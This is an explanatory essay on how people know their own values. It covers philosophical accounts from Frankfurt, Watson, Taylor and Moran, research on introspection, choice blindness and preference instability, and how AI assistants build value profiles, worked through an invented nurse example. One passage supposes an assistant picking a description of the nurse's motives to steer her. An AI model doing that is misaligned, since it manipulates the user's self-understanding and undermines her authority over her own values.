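# Human self-knowledge and AI that helps people understand their own values

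## What it means to know your own values

Self-knowledge, as philosophers use the term, is a person's knowledge of their own mind: what they believe, feel, want and intend. It includes knowledge of their own values, or what they treat as important, which people often lack. Someone who can say at once whether they would like tea may not know whether they want another child, or whether their work matters more to them than living near their parents. Economists infer people's wants from their purchases, psychologists measure them with questionnaires, and philosophers ask what there is to measure. AI systems now also build a picture of what a person cares about from their answers, behaviour or conversations, and can describe it to them.

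According to a review of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Quassim Cassam complains that almost all the literature on self-knowledge deals with trivial cases, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. He wants more work on "substantial self-knowledge", which includes knowledge of your character, aptitudes and deepest values.

Thinking over your reasons may be enough to tell you whether you want something trivial, such as a gin and tonic, but it helps less with a question like whether you want another child. The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Do You Really Want?* sets out the rationalist case for this method, which is that if reasons normally determine what we want, we can learn what we want by thinking over those reasons. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) begins with Katherine, a young woman who is watching her son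 sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She realises that she has been considering the idea for some time, so this may be the answer, but it does not feel decisive, and she cannot tell whether the words were an instruction, a question or something else. She could know every reason for and against a second child and still not know whether she wants one.

### Preference, desire, value and belief

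A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given situation. The options need careful description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who prefer coffee to tea are ranking something more like drinking coffee and drinking tea, not the drinks themselves. Likewise, "she prefers the city" could refer to living there, working there, or being there while someone she loves is ill elsewhere, and she might rank each of these differently.

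A desire is a pull towards something, and you can have one without comparing that thing to anything else. Some writers use the word narrowly. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus considers only desires connected with the prospect of pleasure, and discusses a hungry diner who studies the menu to find out what he wants. Others use the word for nearly anything that can move a person to act.

A value is something a person treats as important across situations and uses to judge options, including their own preferences. A person can believe something is good without using it this way. For example, a smoker watching a film craves a cigarette, which is a desire. He would rather step outside for one than see the ending, which is a preference, and it might change by morning. He also believes that smoking is bad for people. But his health is one of his values only if he considers it when deciding what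 to eat, where to live and what to think of his craving.

Much of the more precise vocabulary comes from three 1970s papers that Watson (1982) reprinted together in *Free Will*: Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) and Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976). They are mainly about freedom and responsibility, but each relies on a different account of what a person wants.

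### Wanting to want

A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not have some desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and Frankfurt uses "will" to mean whichever first-order desire moves a person to act. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act has what he calls a second-order volition.

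A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving is like, so he wants to want the drug. He doesn't want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, which would require wanting the craving to determine what he does.

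Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can intelligibly say that the force moving him is not his own. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but does not care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. All three take the drug, so an observer could not tell them apart from a record of their doses alone.

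A smoker who wishes she were not one may want to stop acting on the craving or to stop having it. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan makes this distinction, drawing on her own years as a smoker. She wanted to stop smoking because of its effects, and would have been satisfied to drop the habit even if the craving remained. Someone else might find the craving itself degrading and want to be rid of it even if they never gave in. Advice that suits one of them, such as avoiding the places where they smoke, might do nothing for the other.

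Frankfurt and Watson disagree about whether a higher-order desire has a better claim to be what the person really wants. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict makes one of his desires more truly his own by forming a second-order volition. Watson objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding it to the conflict gives none of the competing desires a special place. A person could be as indifferent to which of their higher-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his lower-order ones does. Frankfurt had seen the danger of an endless series (do I want to want to want this?) and answered that a person who identifies decisively with a desire leaves no further question open. Watson replies that either this is arbitrary or Frankfurt is admitting that identification, rather than the ordering of desires, makes a desire the person's own.

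Watson seems to have the stronger argument. Second-order desires are useful for describing a conflict within a person, and a reported one is evidence of what the person values, but not conclusive evidence. He adds that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than by inspecting their desires, and that their wishes about their own motives follow from the answer.

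His own proposal separates valuing from desiring. A person can desire something they see no worth in, as when a losing squash player has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. More often, they see some worth in the thing but desire it more strongly than they value it. "What I most want" can therefore mean either what I desire most strongly or what I value most, and the question "what do I really want?" is ambiguous in the same way.

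Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. He concedes that few people have anything so articulate, though most have long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. He also notes that some desires temporarily change a person's judgement, which makes values harder to identify. While such a desire lasts, the person will say that its object is worth having, but they will deny this before and after. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being their value.

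Taylor adds that people differ in the terms they use to judge their desires, as well as in how they rank them. In what he calls weak evaluation, a person weighs one satisfaction against another, such as eating now against swimming first and eating later. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, and may reject one as unworthy even though it competes with nothing else they want. Taylor's example is a man who overeats, who may see his struggle as one between dignity and degradation or as a matter of cholesterol and a shorter life. He refuses the cake in either case, so a record of his refusals would leave out most of what he values in refusing.

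### How an AI system gets a value profile

A value profile is the description or model of a person's values that an AI system builds from data about them. It may be a few sentences of plain text, a list of scores, or a set of numbers inside a statistical model that nobody reads. The data come from questionnaires, logged behaviour or conversation, and many systems could combine these sources.

In a questionnaire, a person answers fixed questions, such as how important independence is to them on a scale from one to six, or which of two jobs they would take. A program can average the answers that bear on each value and store the scores, or it can give the answers to a language model (the kind of program behind chat assistants) to predict how the person would answer new questions. The answers include direct reports of values and stated preferences, which are preferences a person reports in answer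 to a question. Because the designer chooses the questions, the scores will not include any value the designer did not think of.

Logged behaviour is a record of what people do when they use a service, such as what they click, buy, skip, or look at repeatedly without buying. Fitting a model to this record means finding the weights that would make those choices likely. If a worker keeps choosing shorter shifts over better-paid ones, the model gives free time more weight relative to money. Preferences inferred from someone's choices are called revealed preferences. The name is a little misleading, because choices also depend on what was possible at the time. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, gives the usual reasons for caution: circumstances may constrain people, or people may be trading one value off against another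 that the data do not show.

Greenspan describes occasions when she resolved not to smoke, found that she could not concentrate on the paper she was writing, and gave in. After enough of these defeats, a smoker might decide before starting work that she needs to smoke while writing, and put off quitting until the paper is done. The two smokers could buy exactly the same cigarettes, but the first has lost a struggle and the second is following a plan, which may or may not be self-deception.

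A language model generates each reply from the text it is given, and by itself it retains nothing from one chat to the next. A memory feature saves past chats, or short notes drawn from them, and adds the relevant ones to that text. Over months, this can build up a profile of the user without the user setting out to write one. The profile can include things that scores and click logs leave out, especially the user's reasons in their own words. It also includes whatever the user typed at two in the morning, the sort of moment that Watson's definition excludes.

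Li distinguishes thin values from thick ones, drawing on moral philosophy and recent work by Edelman and colleagues, and this distinction explains why the reasons behind a value matter. A thin term such as "bad" evaluates something but hardly describes it, while a thick term such as "cruel" or "honest" does both. On this view, values can also be thin or thick. A thin value comes with little or no account of why anyone should hold it, so it may result from addiction or manipulation. For example, "She prefers the new job" is thin, while "She would think it cowardly to stay" is much thicker and close to what Taylor means by strong evaluation.

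Developers face the same gap between preferences and values when they train a model for everybody. They commonly train it on people's rankings of possible outputs, and Li reports, following Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that most widely deployed systems assume that a system that fits human preferences also fits human values. Whether or not that assumption works for training models, it is risky when applied to a single person, such as the smoker whose preference at ten in the evening conflicts with his value.

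### An invented example: the nurse

In this invented case, a hospital nurse has been offered a better job, running a ward in a city four hours away. Her father is ill, and she is the child who lives nearby. For a year she has used a chat assistant that remembers her conversations. She has asked it about rota disputes and her father's medicines, drafted the job application with it, and on some bad nights just talked. In the spring she wrote that she was tired of carrying out other people's plans. In the summer, after visiting her father, she wrote that she would never forgive herself if she left. She has asked about rents in the new city eleven times and has not replied to the offer. One evening she asks the assistant what she really wants.

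An AI adviser is an AI system used to help a person work out what they value, or what to do given those values. It could do any of four things, some of which require more permission than others.

- **Elicit:** it asks her something that gets her to express a preference or a value, for instance what a good ordinary week would look like in each city.
- **Infer:** it goes beyond what she has said, and concludes from the eleven questions about rent that she has more or less decided to go.
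- **Reflect back:** it puts a claim of that kind to her in words, so that she can accept it, correct it or throw it out.
- **Advise:** it recommends a course of action, such as accepting the post on condition that she can start in six months.

Asking a person about her values, inferring them, and advising her often happen together. A single AI reply can open with a question, present an inference as though she had said it herself, and end with a recommendation. These activities can also happen separately. A shopping site, for example, infers a lot about its customers but tells them almost none of it. Advising a person takes more than a good profile of her, because someone must also judge what her situation allows and which of her values should count most in it.

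Her request raises three questions. The first is whether the assistant's answer is accurate, which depends on whether it is meant to identify her strongest current desire, the thing she values most, or the desire she would like to win. Her reluctance to leave shows how much these can differ. Watson describes a person who is reluctant to move away from their family, and feels guilty at the thought, purely because of their upbringing and not because of any present judgement about what they ought to do. The nurse's remark about never forgiving herself could have the same source, or it could equally be her considered view of what she owes her father. Her own verdict on the assistant's answer is evidence, but perhaps not conclusive. Frankfurt allows that people can want things without knowing it, and can sincerely deny wanting them, and a good deal of psychological research documents how unreliable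 introspection can be.

Another question is who has the authority to give the answer. Taylor discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre that resembles the nurse's, in which a young man must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. Sartre held that no reasoning could settle the matter and that the young man had to choose. Taylor replies that the dilemma is cruel only because the young man did not create the two claims on him by choosing them. If he had, he could end his trouble at any moment by declaring one of them void. If Sartre is right, the assistant has nothing to discover until the nurse chooses, and nobody can choose for her. Taylor thinks there is something she can get right or wrong, so someone else might see it more clearly than she does, although he also holds her responsible for re-examining her own evaluations.

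The remaining question is whether giving the nurse the answer changes her. Taylor thinks that putting what we hold important into words partly shapes it, unlike describing a table. When the man who overeats comes to see his problem as one of health, his motive for controlling himself changes, and his old shame disappears or turns into something else. Taylor still thinks that some descriptions are more truthful than others and that some are self-deluding. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that guilt is keeping her at home, when it could have said love on the same evidence. A month later she may sincerely report whichever it said, and her agreement would then be a poor check on whether the assistant had been right. If it chose the word because of how it would influence her, it may also have manipulated her.

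## Whether introspection can be trusted

The nurse could check the assistant's answer by introspection, which means attending to her own thoughts and feelings. If the assistant tells her that guilt is keeping her at home, she can look for the guilt. Even sceptics usually accept that people can report what they are currently thinking or feeling. But they doubt that people can observe what caused a thought or a choice, and the nurse is asking about a cause.

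### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements. On their account, if someone asks why you enjoyed a party, you think of a plausible reason why people in general enjoy parties, such as liking the other guests, and perhaps check that the people you most dislike weren't there. You may feel that you found the answer by looking inward. The answer may be correct, but only because the general theory happens to fit your case.

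In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody who explained their choice mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

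Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one cause among several, so the reasons people gave could have been partly right. The experiment is also a poor guide to decisions where people do have reasons, because nobody can have a good reason for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings.

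The same article describes a more informative experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group saw no application and guessed how such details would affect people.

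For intelligence, the readers' reports matched the actual effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). The outsiders, women who had read nothing, guessed just as well, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports matched poorly, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

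Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate. A reanalysis of the job-application data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. The correlations also compare group averages. Each woman read only one version of the application, so the experiment could not show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her judgment.

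A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper could be perfectly aware of deciding on a pair of stockings without knowing what caused the decision. This may well answer the sceptics, but it doesn't help the nurse much, because whether love or guilt is keeping her at home is a question about causes.

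The best recent evidence in favour of self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Everyone reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at reporting whether they had used certain shortcuts to reach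 a decision.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices still gave more accurate reports. A sample of decision scientists had underestimated how accurate those people would be.

These results seem compatible with the stocking experiment. The people choosing homes saw nine labelled attributes and later rated the same nine, whereas the shoppers were responding to something they were not considering. Someone choosing a home probably knows that size matters more to her than traffic, but she may not know that she chose a home partly because she saw it last.

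People may fail to report some of their mental processes only because they don't attend to them. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), Morris compares this to an experiment in which people absorbed in a task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk past. If he is right, people could learn to notice these processes, as many therapists already assume. Morris describes the evidence for this as largely indirect, and the hypothesis as mostly untested.

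### Defending an answer you did not give

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. Researchers call the failure to notice *choice blindness* and the sincere but invented explanation *confabulation*.

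Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues in Swedish politics. The trick worked as follows:

1. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page of the survey carried the statements that the experimenters planned to reverse.
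2. When people folded this page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off. This exposed opposite versions of the statements, next to the original ratings.
3. The experimenter asked people to turn back to the first page, read three statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three now had the opposite meaning.
4. To avoid any misunderstanding, the experimenter summed up the apparent position ("so you do agree that...?") before people defended it.

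Someone who had agreed with forbidding mass government surveillance of email would now find the same rating beside a statement in favour of permitting it. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, and 69% missed at least one of their two reversals. The count of corrections is generous, because it includes cases where someone only claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. People caught the reversal more often when their original rating was strong, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

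This doesn't show that the participants had no moral views. People have good reason to trust their own marks on a form, and they know they sometimes misread questions, so a participant who saw the altered page may have inferred that it showed what they had meant. That explanation accounts less well for the coherent arguments participants often built for the opposite of their original position. They could evidently find reasons for either side, so being able to give reasons for an opinion is weak evidence that you held it a minute earlier.

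*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of whether the same trick could affect how people meant to vote. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, experimenters asked people which coalition they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the two sides. While each person in the main group filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a set of answers that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the person's own answers. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side from where they started.

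Their voting intentions also shifted, by an average of 16 millimetres towards the false result on a 100-millimetre line between the two coalitions. In a control group, the average shift towards the true result was less than 2 millimetres. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% switched from firm support for one side to firm support for the other. Around half of the people who resisted the false score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

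The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) adapted the Swedish experiment for the 2015 presidential run-off. Fifty-six people on the streets of Buenos Aires noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but none of those who had backed a candidate changed their mind. Some cited strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about.

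About 3,100 people completed an online version, in which 55% of altered answers went unnoticed. At the end, the website told everyone, regardless of their answers, that a "complex algorithm" had found them closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. The researchers added terms such as "machine learning" to make this sound scientific. Still, only 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

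Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they did not ask to change them. Their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers with a similar level of agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that people detect the alteration without being aware of it. Some participants may instead have felt a slight doubt and not bothered to act on it. Either way, people seem to have kept some trace of their original view, which a count of corrections would not show.

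The Swedish and Argentine results differ on how much a false account of someone's opinions can change, probably partly because the political settings differed. Swedish voters were choosing between two coalitions with detailed platforms, so a person's answers on policy were a reasonable guide to their vote. Argentine voters were choosing between two candidates, only days before a polarised election, in a country where parties do not divide neatly into left and right. A voter there could accept that she had misjudged her own view on a tax and still know which candidate she strongly disliked.

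### Whether the change lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people accepted altered versions of their own answers about political issues. Their attitudes moved in the same direction as the altered answers, and the shift was still present a week later, which suggests they were not merely going along with a false record while an experimenter watched. A related experiment, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, also had sessions about a week apart. The change was largest among people who had been free to explain the false answers at length, which suggests that they were persuaded partly by constructing the argument.

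Other shifts in preference faded or never spread. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the faces experiment in Singapore for *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014). Swapping the photographs moved people's ratings that day towards the face they had supposedly chosen. The effect had gone about two weeks later, although only 25 people took part in the follow-up.

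Before the 2016 US election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues secretly moved people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump towards the middle of the scale (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). People corrected just 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% justified a false overall score showing they were open-minded. Yet the gap between their ratings of the two candidates' competence was as large as in the control group.

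The false feedback therefore changed how people described themselves far more reliably than it changed their overall judgements. The evidence that the effect lasts covers only a week and concerns opinions on particular policies, which are probably easier to change than values such as loyalty to a parent. People's answers also vary between sessions without false feedback, so these studies need a comparison group to show that the feedback caused a change.

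People are also bad at noticing changes in their own opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had a free choice tended to move towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said their opinion had been the same all along, while control subjects remembered their earlier opinions accurately. If an AI system shifted someone's values in this way, asking them whether their values had changed would be a bad test.

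### Whether other people know better

In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire tested which traits people judge best in themselves and which their friends judge better. Her 165 participants rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated them too. She compared these ratings with the participants' results on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which others cannot easily see. Friends were the best judges of traits such as intelligence, where people have a strong motive to flatter themselves. For traits such as talkativeness, everyone did about equally well.

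Vazire studied traits, but her explanation plausibly applies to values too. Though the nurse's friends cannot see how much the thought of leaving troubles her, they may be better able than she is to judge whether she is as devoted to her father as she likes to think.

Unlike a friend, an AI system may have a long written record but no history with the person, and it can process far more of their choices than a human observer could. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues saw every choice and still did worse than the people who had made them. However, the researchers defined the right answer as the output of a statistical model fitted to those same choices. A program running that model would get a perfect score, so the study cannot show that people know their own weights better than a machine does.

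Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people also tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. In one study they ran with colleagues, young academics expected that failing to get tenure would leave them much less happy for years, but those who had failed were about as happy as those who had succeeded. People tend to focus on the event and overlook how much else will be going on and how well they will adapt. Critics reply that part of the error comes from the questions, because people predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general.

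The nurse's remark that she would never forgive herself is a prediction of this kind, and it may well be wrong. But if she was saying what she owes her father, a study of how quickly guilt fades would not show whether she is right.

### Detecting a value or settling it

The question so far has been how accurately people observe what is already in their minds, but philosophers disagree about whether self-knowledge comes from this kind of observation.

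David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of Mind* (1968) presents a detection view of introspection, in which one part of the brain scans another. On this view, the scan and the state it reports are separate, so either can occur without the other, and mistakes are ordinary. You can fail to notice that you resent your brother, just as you can fail to notice a bruise. You usually have better access to your own mind than anyone else has, but the difference is one of degree, and another person may sometimes do better.

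Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that this leaves out what is distinctive about the first person. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you think about the weather rather than search your mind for a belief, and the conclusion you reach is the belief you report. Moran extends this to other attitudes that people hold for reasons. When a person asks whether loyalty to her father matters more to her than her career, she has to consider how much each matters. Her answer has authority because she is the one who makes up her mind, not because she can observe it better than others can.

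Moran illustrates the difference with a patient in psychoanalysis. Her behaviour and her analyst's interpretations convince her that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she considers whether that person betrayed her, she concludes that they did not, or she cannot decide. She knows about her feeling the way someone else might, and Moran thinks something is missing from her self-knowledge even if her belief about herself is true.

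Moran's account fits some states better than others. A smoker can crave a cigarette whether or not she thinks smoking is worthwhile, so she has to notice the craving. Lawlor's Katherine, who could not tell from her reasons whether she wanted a second child, is a harder case for Moran, because wanting a child is not obviously a mere craving. Cassam similarly objects that real people often fail to want what they judge they have most reason to want, so working out what they should want would give them the wrong answer about what they do want.

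The choice blindness experiments are a problem for both views. If introspection detects opinions that already exist, many participants either didn't introspect or trusted a piece of paper over what they found. If people settle their opinions by deliberating, some participants deliberated twice within a few minutes and reached opposite conclusions, the second time starting from a false belief about their first answer. Moran can reply that a person misled about her earlier answer is still the one who has to decide. That seems right, but this authority doesn't prevent someone else from choosing where her deliberation starts.

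The two views differ on what happens when a machine corrects someone. On the detection view, the assistant's claim that guilt is keeping the nurse at home is a second opinion about a fact, so she should compare how often each of them has been right about such things. She might reasonably defer to it about a pattern in her behaviour she has never noticed, but trust herself about how anxious she is. Her immediate sense that the claim fits should count for less, because people so readily explained answers they had never given.

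On Moran's view, the assistant can be right about the nurse without answering her question. Suppose a friend asks a man whether he will repay a loan, and he looks up how often he has repaid loans before. He may predict his own behaviour very well, but the friend wanted to know whether he was committed to paying. In the same way, if the nurse is asking what she should care about most, the assistant's report that she values her career more does not settle it. The assistant can still point out reasons she had overlooked, which she can judge for herself.

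Moran seems to be right about values, and the detection view seems right about cravings, moods and the causes of past choices. But on Watson's account, a value should also show up in what a person does. If the nurse said that her father came first and then did nothing about it for months, the assistant could have good evidence against her claim. It would have much less evidence if she were still deciding, because anyone might ask eleven questions about rent while making up their mind.

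## What people say they prefer

The assistant could ask the nurse whether she would rather take the job or stay near her father. Her answer is reliable if she would give it again under the same conditions, and valid if it matches what she actually prefers. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid. The nurse's answer could be too, since she might tell everyone for a year that she would rather stay because she thinks a good daughter would say so. If she said "stay" on Monday and "go" on Thursday, and nothing had happened in between, her answers would be unreliable, and it would be unclear whether either was valid.

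### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can give very reliable answers that cannot all be valid. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other offered a larger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

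Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had done this. He chose between the same two bets three times and priced each of them three times:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 400 points (35 chances in 36) |
| Lose | 150 points (25 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 chance in 36) |
| Expected value | about 385 points | about 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |
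| Prices he gave | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The expected value is the average result of playing a bet many times. For bet A it is (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) ÷ 36, and for bet B it is (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) ÷ 36, so the two are nearly equal.

A researcher who had only asked the student to choose would have concluded that he had a settled preference for B, while one who had only asked for prices would have concluded that he had a settled preference for A. He would lose points if he acted on both sets of answers. Suppose he starts with A and is willing to buy or sell at the prices he gave. He swaps A for B, which he chose over A, then sells B for 400 and buys A back for 550. He now has the bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

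Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. A follow-up in Las Vegas, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

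The two bets are worth nearly the same, so the student may not have cared much which he got. But someone without a preference might have wavered, and he answered consistently each way he was asked. The two answers differed, and it is hard to see why either should count as the true one.

### Arbitrary starting points

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which has nothing to do with what a product is worth. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Some of these answers could lead to a real sale, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

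The fifth of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest digits would pay $16. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, because people's later numbers shift towards the first one. The students ranked the products much more consistently than they priced them. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

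Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a shopper would accept anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her preferences don't settle whether to buy the ordinary bottle at $25, but when asked, she says yes. To be consistent, she then has to say yes to the rare bottle at $25 too, and put a higher price on it than on the ordinary one. Her later answers will be orderly, but they all depend on a first answer that could easily have been different.

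The students might have known too little about the products, so Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an unpleasant 30-second tone to make sure they knew what they were pricing. Those who had first considered hearing it again for 10 cents then asked for about 40 cents on average to hear more, while those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Hearing the sound repeatedly did not weaken the effect. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

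Survey designers often check whether a person's answers are consistent. These experiments suggest that consistency is weak evidence of validity, because people make their later answers fit the first. The experiments also give some reason to trust people's rankings of similar things more than the amounts they state. If the assistant asked the nurse what pay rise would make up for living four hours from her father, her answer might depend heavily on the first figure anyone mentioned.

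### Asking the same moral question ten times

Moral preferences might be more stable than the prices people state. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable moral preferences are by repeatedly asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They invited 30 people in one study and 82 in another to ten sessions of 60 cases each over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. The results cover only the people who answered at least 300 cases, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

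In one of the harder cases, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more hours a week. Participants chose Patient A 63% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person gave their more common answer to a repeated case, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Stability was about 99% on uncontroversial cases, where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial cases in the larger study. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial cases at roughly 10 to 18%. Individuals differed widely, and only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any repeated case.

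Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time and the opposite answer 14% of the time will contradict herself on about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If a survey includes the question only once, there is a 14% chance that it will record the answer she usually rejects.

Answers were less stable when the choice was harder. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used those weights to score both patients. Stability fell as the two scores got closer. The number of details that differed mattered much less. In one uncontroversial case, the patients differed on all five details, and stability was still 99%.

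The researchers also trained a program on each session and compared the programs' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Programs trained on two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for programs trained on different people, so people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a program learns from so few answers, but programs trained on a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed about 88% of the time.

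A larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), had similar results. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

### Why an answer changes

The most reassuring explanation is that people have fixed preferences and report them with some random error. Both kidney studies use a statistical model of this kind. If *d* is the gap between a person's scores for the two patients, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)). A gap of 5 gives a probability of 99%, a gap of 1.8 gives 86%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Someone whose weights never changed would still change their answers in close cases, and asking them repeatedly would reveal what they preferred.

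Carelessness is probably not the main source of this noise. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the controversial cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they gave it.

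Some people may have changed their minds. If so, their answers should change and stay changed, and answers from sessions further apart should agree less. Keswani and colleagues did find less agreement between more distant sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Nearly half of their participants also came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were getting tired. Repeating a case within a single session, as the researchers did, is a useful check, because someone who contradicts herself within one sitting has probably not changed her values.

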